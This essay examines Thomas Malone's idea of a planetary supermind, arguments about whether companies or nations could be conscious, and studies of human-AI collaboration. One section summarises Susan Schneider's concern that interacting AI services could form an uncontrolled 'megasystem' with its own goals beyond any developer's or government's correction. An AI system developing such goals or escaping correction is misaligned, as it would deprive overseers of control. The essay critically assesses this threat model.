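# Thomas W. Malone on the global mind, collective wisdom and climate change

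## Malone's book and the case for a planetary supermind

Thomas W. Malone is a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how groups of people, with or without computers, act intelligently. He earned a first degree in applied mathematics and computer science, then a doctorate in cognitive and social psychology at Stanford. Malone (2012), in *Collective Intelligence*, a talk for the website Edge, recalled writing on his college application that he wanted to help with problems that arise when technology changes faster than society can adapt. He wrote *The Future of Work* (2004), on how businesses organise themselves, and became founding director of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, where in 2012 he was spending most of his time on Climate CoLab, an online platform for proposals on climate change. The centre's page for Malone's *Superminds*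 credits him with 11 patents and with co-founding four software companies. *Superminds* (2018) is mostly about organisations, but it ends with the idea that all the people and computers on Earth can count as a single mind.

Throughout this work, Malone asks how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. He put the question that way in the 2012 talk and almost word for word in the slides of *Human-Computer Collaboration* (Malone, 2019). His emphasis is on connection. Interviewed for *Superminds*, an article for the consultancy Deloitte (Guszcza and Schwartz, 2019), he said that people overestimate artificial intelligence and underestimate "hyperconnectivity", his word for linking people at new scales and in new ways. He also said that the most advanced programs had less general intelligence than a five-year-old,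 a comparison that is now dated.

### What counts as a supermind

A supermind is "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent", and collective intelligence is the property that every supermind has. Malone explains the definition word by word in the first chapter of *Superminds* (Perlego's electronic edition), and this explanation already contains most of what he needs to argue for a planetary supermind. The individuals can be of any size and kind. A barista is an individual in a coffee shop, the shop is an individual in the local coffee market, and the barista's own mind is a supermind whose members are neurons. Tables and coffee beans can also belong to a supermind. The words "acting together" exclude four empty cups on the ground, and two strangers making coffee in different cities on the same morning. Acting together does not require cooperation or a common goal.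 InnoCentive, which runs online contests for scientists, qualifies because the rivals are all working on the same problem.

The word "seem" matters most, because superminds, Malone writes, "exist only in the eye of the beholder". An observer identifies the group, its actions and the connections between them, and chooses the goals by which to judge it. Two observers can identify different superminds on the same street and both be right. Nobody in the group has to hold those goals. For example, a parks official may ask whether a city's ice cream trucks give visitors good ice cream at a reasonable price, while each owner just wants to make money. A software start-up that goes out of business can still count as a supermind, provided the observer saw it trying to do something intelligent.

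Malone's slides divide superminds into five kinds by how they reach a decision.

| Kind | How the group decides |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | It delegates decisions to particular members |
| Democracy | Members vote |
| Market | Buyers and sellers agree in pairs, and the agreements add up to the group's decision |
| Community | Members reach an informal consensus, based on shared norms and reputations |
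| Ecosystem | The law of the jungle and the survival of the fittest |

Some of this can be measured in small groups. Malone distinguishes specialised intelligence, the ability to achieve specific goals in a given setting, from general intelligence, the ability to achieve many different goals in different settings. With Anita Woolley of Carnegie Mellon, Chris Chabris of Union College and others, he looked for general intelligence in groups. As Malone described it in 2012, about 200 groups of two to five people did some five to ten tasks together in the laboratory. They listed uses for a brick, answered IQ test questions as a group, planned a shopping trip under constraints and put up Lego buildings under complicated rules. A single statistical factor, the collective intelligence factor, predicted how well a group did across the tasks. The researchers calculated it as a weighted average of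 each group's results, choosing the weights that best predicted performance on all the tasks.

Surprisingly, a group's score correlated only moderately with the average intelligence of its members and with that of its most intelligent member. It also correlated significantly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes, how evenly they shared the conversation, and the proportion of women. The eye-reading scores largely accounted for the correlation with the proportion of women. Most of the other factors considered, which included personality and the group's psychological safety, did not correlate significantly. These findings are correlational and come from groups small enough to sit around a table.

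### From a firm to the planet

The library catalogue of the University of Southern Indiana lists the book's contents in seven parts. The first five define superminds, bring in computers, and go through how groups decide, create, sense, remember and learn. Part VI applies the idea to corporate strategic planning, climate change and the risks of artificial intelligence. Part VII, "Where are we headed?", has two chapters, "Hello, internet, are you awake?" and "The global mind". The planetary claim therefore comes at the very end, but it needs no machinery beyond the first chapter. Assembled from that chapter and from Malone's talks and articles, the extension runs like this:

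1. A firm is a supermind, equipment included. In Quartz's *Is Apple conscious?*, Malone's own adaptation from the book, "the supermind called Apple" takes in all the employees together with the machines, buildings and other resources they use in their work.
2. The members need not be human. Malone told Guszcza and Schwartz that collective intelligence can arise in a group of people and computers, or of computers alone, or of bees or bacteria.
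3. Superminds nest. If a shop can be a member of a market, a firm can be a member of an economy, and the definition sets no upper limit.
4. Members may compete. Rival firms and hostile states qualify so long as their actions connect.
5. On Earth the actions connect more and more, largely through the internet.
6. An observer can find some of the results intelligent. Malone's stock examples are Wikipedia and Google's search engine, which harvests the pages and links that millions of people create.

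In Malone's account, all the people and computers on the planet make up one supermind. In 2012 he cautiously described it as "becoming increasingly useful to think of" them as a global brain. getAbstract's summary of *Superminds* describes a global mind that encompasses all the other superminds. Given what the book's first chapter says about observers, this global mind is a perspective, like seeing a row of coffee vendors as a market, and not something anyone could discover the way astronomers discover a planet.

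Of Malone's five kinds of supermind, the planet looks most like an ecosystem, since no government or electorate covers the Earth and markets settle only some questions. In an ecosystem, whoever has the power to get what they want gets it, which is very different from what most people understand by "mind".

### Is the claim true by definition?

If an observer decides both what seems intelligent and which goals to credit, it is hard to see what could count against a global mind. Governments, laboratories and firms that bring an epidemic under control would qualify, because they acted together in a way that seems intelligent. They would also qualify if they tried and failed, since the failed start-up qualified. The definition excludes the cups and the two strangers because they don't act together, and it would presumably have excluded the Earth of 1400, whose hemispheres had no contact. Today's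 Earth qualifies because nobody disputes that the internet links people's actions, but saying it has a global mind tells us little more than that it has a communications network.

Malone's first chapter partly answers the objection that a planetary supermind's intelligence depends on the observer. He argues that every judgement of intelligence assumes goals, even when it concerns a single person. He imagines a clever, rebellious girl from his high school filling in the answer sheet of an intelligence test so that the marks form a pretty flower. The usual scoring would miss her intelligence entirely. So if dependence on an observer made the planetary claim meaningless, it would also make ordinary claims about clever people meaningless.

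I think the example works against him, or at least a critic can turn it around.

The scorer is wrong about the girl because she has a goal of her own, and anyone who learns what it is can correct the score. The official can't make that mistake about the ice cream trucks, having supplied the goal. The planet is like the trucks. Unless someone can show that humanity as a whole pursues a goal regardless of what observers care about, the global mind's intelligence is a measure of how well it meets a goal the observer chose.

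Malone's better reply is that the view is useful. He writes in the first chapter that observers who group things differently "get different insights". In an interview with Singapore Management University (2024), he called "supermind" shorthand for a collectively intelligent system and recommended the concept as an "evocative new way of viewing AI", as a partner in human groups and not a rival. This defence requires only that the definition be useful, and at small scale it has been, in two lines of research whose results could have come out otherwise. Asking what makes a group clever led to the collective intelligence factor and its unexpected correlates. With Yiftach Nagar, Malone also trained programs to predict the next play in American football and let them trade alongside people in prediction markets, where participants buy and sell shares in forecasts. Malone reports in his slides that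 people and computers combined were more accurate than either alone.

For the planet, usefulness would have to mean results of the same sort, but a factor analysis needs many groups doing the same tasks, and there is only one Earth. An observer would instead have to compare the world's performance over time, fixing the goals in advance (how fast it identifies a new pathogen, say, or how well it forecasts harvests) and predicting that performance improves as connections multiply. If the intelligence is general, performance should improve across unrelated goals together, not only where someone has paid for better instruments. Cutting links should make performance worse. The results should also go beyond what an economist or political scientist would already expect from studying separate states, firms and markets, which would be hard to show.

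Malone grants in the 2012 talk that "collective stupidity is just as possible as collective intelligence", and he wants to know which conditions lead to each. That question would have discoverable answers even if everyone agreed that the existence of the global mind was a matter of definition.

### Wells, Teilhard and Heylighen

Earlier writers had stricter criteria for calling the world a brain. In 1937 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia to a congress of librarians and archivists in Paris, and he published *World Brain* the next year. A large staff would keep the encyclopaedia up to date, and everyone could consult it. The Marginalian's *The World Brain* quotes him hoping for "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself" and insisting that it would need a "Competent Receiver", a public educated well enough to use it. Whether Wells's brain exists is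 a factual question. It did not exist in 1938, and he was asking people to build it.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, thought that evolution was already building a planetary mind. He called it the noosphere, a layer of thought and communication around the Earth, and expected consciousness to rise as the connections within it multiplied, ending in spiritual union. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he presented this as a biological account that left the theological account of human destiny in place. Robert Wright's *The God Test* (2026) extends the idea to AI. According to Undark's *Book Review* (2026), Wright regards each AI as a brain of brains, because it has absorbed so much of humanity's knowledge, and a noosphere full of them as a "brain of brains of brains". He also argues that the process could have a purpose, which the reviewer considers possibly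 the book's most contentious claim. Malone's definition does not require a purpose or a direction.

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is closer to Malone in subject and much stricter about what qualifies. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012), he sorts his predecessors into three families and criticises each. Organicists such as Herbert Spencer, who likened society to a living body, overlook conflict and so tend to favour the status quo. Encyclopaedists such as Wells trust too much in rational planning. Emergentists such as Teilhard assume that a global brain will simply appear once there is enough communication. Some emergentists had argued that a new level of organisation must be near because the brain has 10 billion neurons and humanity was approaching 10 billion people. Heylighen points out that the accepted figure for neurons had become 100 billion.

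Heylighen's main objection concerns free riders, members who take the benefits of a group and contribute nothing. Evolution has occasionally turned competitors into parts of a larger whole, as when single cells became multicellular organisms, but only where controls kept free riders in check. People still waver between solidarity and selfishness, and Heylighen concluded that humanity "cannot as yet be viewed as a superorganism". Malone's definition avoids this obstacle because members of a supermind need not cooperate. Heylighen looked for mechanisms, and with Donald Campbell he proposed that pressure to conform, spreading with communication, could restrain free riders. With Johan Bollen he designed algorithms that would strengthen frequently used chains of hyperlinks and eventually replace them with a single link, much as synapses strengthen with use. Engineers can test this design by building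 it and measuring whether people find answers faster.

By 2016 Heylighen was more willing to describe the Global Brain as one entity. He and Marta Lenartowicz defined it as the self-organising network of all people and the technologies that connect them, and wrote of "a single superorganism". In *Wiring the global brain* (PESA Agora, 2019), Michael Peters, a philosopher of education, quotes the definition and calls it incomplete because it leaves out who owns the infrastructure. Undersea cables carry 99 per cent of internet data, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon own stakes in a fast-growing number of them. The same complaint applies to Malone's version, since someone who regards the whole planet as one mind can easily forget to ask who charges for the connections.

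### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Ownership is central for Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues from four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". Such a system may be superintelligent, outdoing humans in every way, or it may be a "savant", with extreme abilities and significant deficits.
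2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the internet, includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines, and is a complex adaptive system, meaning that its many parts adapt to one another and the whole can behave in unexpected ways.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" in that system, both feeding it information and receiving feedback, whether through brain implants or just a phone.
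4. If all of this holds, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider holds that savants already exist in the form of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Malone's book is dated on this point, because in 2018 he could treat general intelligence as what people bring to the group. Schneider counts chatbots as general intelligences too, though unlike human ones. She also thinks social media users are already nodes, since the algorithms learn from what users do and influence what they do next. She leaves open whether the second premise is already true, because a global brain could have hidden capacities, and expects it to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue.

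Her argument also includes a step that rests on definition. She counts human users among the parts of a global brain, so she needs almost no further argument to go from their being in a feedback loop with the system to their being part of it. But a regular customer is in a feedback loop with a shop without being part of the shop. Her second premise can at least be false, which is harder to say of the claim about a global mind. She also claims less than the older writers did. Her global brain need not be the entire internet, there may be several, and she does not claim that any of them would have feelings or self-awareness.

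Schneider worries about control. A company or state might keep its global brain "leashed", or the system might develop goals of its own. Worse, AI services built by different, often competing, companies might combine. Each company works on the safety of its own product, but once the services interact across the internet, they could organise themselves into a "megasystem" whose behaviour no developer planned and which no company or government has the authority to correct. Schneider writes that studying one chatbot to foresee this is like focusing on a single bird to explain a flock. Her evidence is suggestive at best. She cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's competing AI teams stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. This shows that interacting systems can find strategies their makers had not foreseen, but not that commercial services could merge into something with goals.

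Schneider adds a difficulty she calls the network identification problem. One app can serve several AI networks at once, and some participants may be hidden, so even specialists may be unable to tell where the network they are part of begins and ends. Malone lets the observer draw the boundary, and two observers who draw it differently can both be right. Schneider holds that an observer can draw it in the wrong place and fail to notice the system that is shaping their beliefs.

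## Whether a company, the internet or humanity could be conscious

If a global mind is a perspective an observer takes on the planet, it need not feel anything. Malone thinks some groups might, and his first example is Apple. When Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, spoke at MIT's commencement, Malone asked him whether the company was conscious. Cook thought carefully, then answered for several minutes. He said that of course it was, since Apple was an organism like a person, with values and goals. Malone agrees, and in the Quartz adaptation he calls the claim "closer to being literally true than just metaphorical".

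### Five senses of "conscious"

Malone tests Apple against five common meanings of "conscious". One is awareness, which means reacting to the world around you. Apple sends a download to someone who buys a song on iTunes and greets someone who walks into one of its stores. It responded to changes in the phone and computer markets with the iPhone in 2007, and sued Samsung over iPhone patents in 2011. Malone notes that the stores are "awake" only at certain hours, while iTunes always is, and that all of this is much more complex than a thermostat switching on a furnace.

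As evidence that Apple is self-aware, Malone says that it tracks its own finances and market share and presents an image of itself to the public. In the first class he taught at MIT, he showed Apple's "1984" commercial, in which a young athlete smashes a screen showing a Big Brother figure. Apple also runs an internal school, Apple University, where managers study how the company made its past decisions.

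Every firm needs profit, but Malone says Apple also has the goal of making good products for their own sake. Companies often make this claim, so he supports it with evidence from how Apple was organized. Under Steve Jobs, only Jobs and the chief financial officer answered for the profit-and-loss statement, and other managers rarely had to produce a financial analysis.

His fourth sense of consciousness is the integration of information. Most large companies have a division for each product. But at Apple the heads of hardware, software, marketing, retail and operations report directly to the chief executive, so they combine their points of view only at the top, largely in a meeting on Monday mornings.

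These four are easy to grant. The philosopher Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, follows David Chalmers in separating consciousness as awareness from consciousness as experience. A system has awareness if it can tell things apart, combine information, report its own states and control its behaviour. Observers can check for these abilities from outside, and List holds that organised groups literally have awareness. His example is his own university, which goes to sleep in the vacation, when its email servers send automatic replies, and wakes if the press uncovers a scandal. But a robot could have awareness in this sense without experiencing anything.

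The case for integration is the weakest of the four. Malone counts Apple's centralised structure as evidence for it, but the more a company sends everything up to one person, the more of the integrating happens in that person's head rather than across the company.

The fifth sense of consciousness is experience, or whether there is anything it is like to be Apple. Apple had about 90 days of cash left when Jobs returned in 1997, and Malone suggests it may have felt something like hunger, even panic. He compares its drive to create new products to lust, and says that when Jobs died it may have felt something like the pain of losing a leg. Malone calls this speculation and says nobody will ever know, but he thinks it shortsighted, and perhaps prejudiced, to rule out the possibility that Apple has experiences.

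Every fact Malone cites would be the same if Apple felt nothing. Anyone who saw the bank balance in 1997 had reason to panic, and people who knew Jobs grieved for him. The first four senses of "conscious" are defined by behaviour, but in the fifth sense behaviour is at best a sign of consciousness, and Malone needs an argument that it is one.

### Employees and neurons

Malone expects readers to object that the individual people at Apple are conscious but Apple isn't. He replies that none of Apple's actions could have happened without the rest of the group, and that the same reasoning would imply that your brain is not conscious, "only the individual neurons in it".

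The first reply proves little. List points out that two people can carry a piano downstairs together, which neither could do alone. We can explain this fully by what each person intends, without supposing that the pair has a mind of its own.

The second reply refutes the argument that Apple can't be conscious because its parts do everything, since the same is true of the brain, which is conscious. It doesn't show that Apple is conscious, because livers and traffic jams are made of parts too.

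Apple also differs from a brain. Each of us knows first-hand that a brain can support experience, and as far as anyone can tell, single neurons have none that would explain it. Nobody knows first-hand whether Apple has experiences, and its employees' ordinary consciousness already explains why the company acts intelligently. Malone therefore needs to identify a property that makes a brain conscious as a whole, and to give evidence that groups have it too.

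### Phi

Malone's candidate for a measure of consciousness is integrated information, or phi. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, holds that consciousness is integrated information. A system has a lot of it if the system has many possible states (differentiation) and the state of each part depends on the others (integration). A digital camera with a million light sensors can register an enormous number of scenes, but each sensor responds only to its own patch of the scene, so the camera's phi is zero.

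Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, give this formula:

φ = Σₖ H(Mᵏ₀ | Mᵏ₁) − H(X₀ | X₁)

X₀ and X₁ are the states of the whole system at an earlier and a later moment, and Mᵏ₀ and Mᵏ₁ are the states of its k-th part at those moments. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once you know B. The first term adds up the uncertainty about the past that remains when you look at each part separately, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when you look at the whole system at once. Phi is the first minus the second. Tononi's version also requires dividing the system where its two halves are most independent, so a system with one weak link gets a low score.

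Suppose there are two nodes, each on or off, with all four combinations equally likely at the start.

| What the nodes do at each step | Uncertainty left, parts taken separately | Uncertainty left, whole system | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap states | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Each repeats its own state | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each changes at random | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

When the nodes swap states, each node's present state is the other's previous one. You can't infer a node's past from its own present state, but you can work out the past of both from the pair. Two people who strictly alternate in speaking interact in an orderly way but have a phi of 0, because you can work out whether one of them was speaking before from whether that person is speaking now.

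### Three studies of groups

A preprint with the same title, Engel and Malone (2017), also describes three studies, but the two versions differ in what they report.

The first used recordings of 68 four-person groups from the Boston area, who solved Sudoku puzzles and copied text into a shared document, among other tasks. Some groups talked face to face, and others used text chat. The researchers recorded who was speaking or typing at each moment, ignoring the content, and compared each group's phi with its collective intelligence factor. The preprint gives correlations of 0.401 for the face-to-face groups and 0.352 for those online. The journal version pools them and reports a correlation of 0.370 across 61 groups, or 0.290 without one borderline outlier. At 0.370, phi accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores.

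The association is real but may have a mundane explanation. Earlier work had already linked collective intelligence to how evenly members share the conversation, and a member who rarely speaks adds little to the group's phi. Engel and Malone list participation among the alternative explanations that researchers should test against phi, and say that simpler measures might predict performance equally well.

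In the second study, the researchers took Wikipedia's list of 1,000 "vital" articles, excluded the site's front page, and computed phi for the editors active in the 30, 60 and 90 days before an article changed quality grade. Higher grades were only weakly associated with higher phi, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.13 in the preprint. After controls for the number of editors and edits per editor, only two of the four higher grades (B and A) differed significantly from the lowest, C, and the highest grade, "Featured", was not one of them. The journal version's main text omits the rank correlations and reports that quality as a whole still made a significant difference after the controls (p = 0.005).

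The third study examines the internet, which comes closest to a global mind. Engel and Malone used twelve minutes of traffic, recorded about six months apart on one internet backbone link in San Jose between 2008 and 2014. Between about 200,000 and 1.6 million machines sent data each minute. The phi calculation becomes unstable at around 200 machines, so they repeatedly sampled 100 and averaged the results. Phi rose over the six years, and growth in the number of machines can't explain the rise because the sample size stayed the same.

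The rise in phi may also partly reflect how it was measured. New hardware at the recording site in 2011–12 produced a noticeable drop in phi, which Engel and Malone adjusted for when estimating the trend. Two-thirds of the calculations at first gave no value or an impossible one, a problem they fixed by removing the machines whose activity varied least. Three sampling methods that follow connections between machines showed the rise, but picking machines at random did not. Engel and Malone had expected this, because a random sample may miss the interactions. But when they used only the first 10 million packets of each minute, random sampling showed the steepest rise of all, which their explanation doesn't account for.

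All three studies also have a measurement problem. Tononi's theory defines phi by what would happen if someone put the system into every possible state, so calculating it requires a complete model of the system's rules. Engel and Malone had only records of activity, so they used two approximations devised by Adam Barrett and Anil Seth and assumed, without testing, that each system's statistics stayed stable over time. Pedro Mediano, Seth and Barrett later compared six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight nodes and found that no two agreed consistently (*Measuring Integrated Information*, 2018). A high score on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that a system has high phi as Tononi defines it.

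The preprint speculates about consciousness anyway. People perform better when they are more conscious, and groups perform better when their phi is higher. If the internet is conscious in some sense, its consciousness should be growing, and its phi is growing. The preprint adds that none of this proves groups can be conscious. The journal version drops the discussion and says only that neuroscientists consider this kind of complexity necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. When Robson reported on the work in *Are we close to solving the puzzle of consciousness?*, Malone said that group consciousness would remain speculation until scientists could be sure that integrated information is a sign of consciousness in individuals.

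### The exclusion rule

Tononi's own version of his theory rules out a conscious Apple. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start from the observation that experience is definite. When you see a blue book on a shelf, you don't also have a second, thinner experience of the same scene without the blue. They infer that among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. Two people in conversation form a system with some phi, but far less than either brain has, so each person is conscious and the pair is not. In their worked example, five small clusters each have a phi of 0.19 and the larger system containing them has 0.03, so only the clusters qualify as conscious. Tononi and Koch apply the rule to the United States and conclude that its 300 million citizens have no collective experience.

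Tononi and Koch also give a reason to doubt that the internet is conscious. They suspect that a digital computer, whatever software it runs, breaks up into many tiny systems with very low phi, so a network of such computers would have little consciousness.

Engel and Malone reply in the preprint that the rule has absurd consequences. Under it, if the members of an online democracy became more and more tightly connected, they would all lose consciousness the moment the democracy's phi exceeded that of a single brain, even though nothing in their heads had changed. They propose weakening or dropping the rule, so that conscious people could belong to a conscious group.

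The objection is good, but dropping the rule would cause more problems than they allow. Without it, every overlapping cluster of neurons with some phi would have its own experience, so an ordinary brain would contain a vast number of minds. The theory also relies on the rule to explain what happens to patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the hemispheres. As the connection weakens, the phi of the whole brain falls below that of each half, and one mind becomes two. Anyone who wants to count Apple as conscious needs a replacement rule that includes companies but still excludes the overlapping clusters within a brain.

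List uses integrated information theory to argue tentatively that groups lack conscious experience, partly because most groups probably integrate far less information than a brain. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that he concludes this too quickly, since a group could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious.

### How the theory has fared

Tononi's theory has some clinical evidence. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone awake, many regions respond in a complex pattern. Under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, Robson reports, the response becomes much simpler. Under ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive but often dreaming vividly, the response stays complex. These measurements are rough stand-ins for phi, and the neuroscientist Daniel Toker told Robson that the idea was "pretty much completely untested".

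In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a large study later published in *Nature*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested Tononi's theory against the rival theory that consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a leading part. Supporters of both theories, including Tononi and Koch, agreed in advance which results would count as passing or failing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 participants as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

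Tononi's theory did well on two predictions. Areas at the back of the brain carried information about what people saw, and activity there lasted about as long as the image did. But the theory also predicted that those areas would stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasted, and they didn't. This matters because the theory's central claim is that the connections within a network determine consciousness. The rival theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent.

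A later paper, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, describes the outcome as a setback for both central predictions, with no winner. The experiment tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness but did not test phi, so Tononi could keep the mathematics and change the claims about anatomy. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan further tests in monkeys and mice. Tests on single brains will not settle whether the exclusion rule holds for groups of people.

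Malone's case might be stronger if the rival theory, global broadcasting, were correct. List observes that such a theory permits group consciousness in principle, since an organisation can gather information from many sources and redistribute it. Apple's Monday meeting does roughly that. But List worries that the theory explains awareness and only assumes that experience comes with it.

### A conscious United States

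The most developed case for group consciousness is *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014), which doesn't depend on phi. It addresses materialists, who believe that consciousness comes from how matter is organised and not from an immaterial soul.

1. Materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious.
2. They should accept that aliens who behave as we do would be conscious, however odd their bodies. He imagines "supersquids", whose brains lie in detachable limbs that communicate by light, and "antheads", mammoth-like creatures who enjoy Shakespeare and whose heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons.
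3. Those aliens show that a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and can have other creatures as its parts.
4. With rabbits on the list, the being need not be clever.
5. The United States has the features materialists usually cite: it processes a great deal of information, pursues goals, monitors itself and responds flexibly to threats.

In the fifth step, he compares the number of connections in a brain and in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, with 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in each eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. He grants that quantity isn't enough, and points to what the country does with the information. For example, its army goes around mountains, its census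 counts its own members, and its diplomats announce its positions.

Unlike the neuron analogy, this argument gives a reason to think that what makes brains conscious is also present in the group. It rests on the assumption that the right organisation is enough for experience. A materialist can reject that assumption and hold that consciousness requires neurons, but must then also deny that the supersquids are conscious.

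Simon Cocking, reviewing *Superminds* for Irish Tech News, wrote that when asked whether Apple is conscious, "you feel like exclaiming, no of course it is not". Most readers would probably say the same, but he offered no argument. Schwitzgebel agrees that a conscious country is a bizarre idea, but he says much of physics is bizarre too, and he doesn't think strangeness is much of a guide to what is real. List cites a study in which people readily attributed intentions to groups but were much less willing to attribute feelings to them, and another suggesting that this reluctance varies between cultures.

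Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers materialists a principle for resisting Schwitzgebel's conclusion. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle looks ad hoc and may not rule out consciousness in existing groups anyway.

Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the country's abilities may come almost entirely from the abilities of its people and hardly at all from the relations between them, as if two clever pilots were steering an anthead from inside its hump. This also seems to be the strongest objection to the idea that Apple is conscious. Malone can partly answer it with the collective intelligence studies, in which a group's score depended only moderately on its members' intelligence. But the groups could do the tasks only because each member could already read, count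 and reason.

Daniel Dennett objected that calling the United States conscious is misleading because its behaviour is so limited compared with a person's. Schwitzgebel replied that the country does more than any individual, but added that this may not be true of humanity as a whole. This matters for the global mind because the United States can threaten, negotiate with and embargo other countries, while humanity has no government to act for it and no other humanity to deal with.

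The smaller group also has the stronger case under Malone's first four senses of consciousness. Apple has a budget, official statements and a meeting where its information comes together. Humanity watches for asteroids and counts its own population, but largely through national agencies. The internet carries far more information than Apple does, but it is hard to name a goal that the whole network pursues.

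## Whether a smarter global mind would be a wiser one

Even if humanity has no single goal, its combined choices can turn out well or badly. In 2012 Malone said that humanity's fate may depend on whether its collective decisions are "not just smart, but also wise". He used almost the same words in a 2019 discussion of *Superminds* with Guszcza and Schwartz, and in *Shaping a collaborative future*, a 2024 interview in Asian Management Insights.

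He does not define "wise" in any of the three. Intelligence, he told Guszcza and Schwartz, is the ability to achieve goals. On wisdom he said only that we should ask which values matter most to us, "what values we think are most wise", and shape our superminds to achieve them. Explaining wise choices by wise values tells us little about what wisdom is. He also doesn't specify who "we" are. The centre's page for *Superminds* lists a talk he gave in Santiago in January 2019, "How superminds can help us become the species we want to be", whose title makes what people want the standard. But people want different things, and some of those with most at stake, such as children and people not yet born, have no say.

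Malone's definition of a supermind makes this gap harder to fill. If an observer chooses the goals by which to judge a group's intelligence, a wise group may just be one that does well by the goals the observer thinks best. People would still have to argue about which goals those are. The collective intelligence factor can't settle that argument, since a group that scores highly on it should plan well whether the goal is a shopping trip or a burglary.

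Wisdom could instead be a separate ability to notice that a goal is bad and change it. Researchers could test groups for this by giving each one a target, revealing halfway through that reaching it will hurt somebody outside the group, and seeing which groups stop. In the experiments behind the collective intelligence factor, the researchers set the tasks and scored how well the groups did them, so a group had no way to show this ability.

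### A market that works well and does harm

Malone gives social media as an example of a group that reaches its goal but does harm. In the 2024 interview he said that companies often design news feed algorithms to maximise advertising revenue rather than to serve users, and that people can become addicted as a result. Platforms sell users' time and attention to advertisers, but the users are not party to the sale.

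Suppose an extra hour of scrolling is worth 10 cents to an advertiser and costs the platform 2 cents to provide. At a price of 6 cents, each side gains 4 cents, so they trade. If the user loses 12 cents' worth of sleep and concentration, net of any enjoyment, the three together are 4 cents worse off. Economists call the user's loss an externality. A better algorithm finds more such hours to sell, so the harm grows as the market serves its buyers and sellers better.

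Malone's other kinds of supermind could correct this. In 2019 he said that leaving fake news to markets hadn't worked very well so far. Governments could regulate it, or respected organisations could rate the credibility of news sources, which would use a community's judgement. In the advertising example, a tax of 12 cents an hour would end the trade, because the buyer and seller together gain only 8 cents. In Malone's account, governments are hierarchies that enforce laws, elections choose those governments, and the elections in some sense reflect values that come from communities.

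This correction works only if the market leaves voters and communities able to make it. Malone held in 2012 that groups can be collectively stupid, and in 2024 he added that computers can make them more so, "like when fake news influences voters in a democracy". Better information would help misinformed voters get what they want, but it would also help advertisers and platforms, which already get what they want, sell more hours. A society can have both problems, and the feeds that sell the hours may also carry the fake news.

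Between countries the correction is weaker still, because their rivalry is what Malone calls an ecosystem.

### Do computers at least make groups smarter?

A global mind could be smarter without being wiser, and the claim that computers will make it smarter also needs evidence. In Malone's football experiment, people and programs together predicted better than either did alone. He and two colleagues later collected many more results, and in most of them the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

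*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two combined. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. The figures below are Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

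| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helps people, but on average the two together score lower than the better of them alone. The drop from −0.23 (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) to −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) doesn't show that combined performance is getting worse, because the intervals overlap. The newer figure is also based on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself.

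In the 2024 analysis, combinations showed a loss when the task was to decide between fixed options (−0.27) and a gain when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain could be zero, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers hypothesise that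 people who know the subject can also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who don't will overrule it at the wrong times. If that is right, better AI will do more tasks better alone than with a person.

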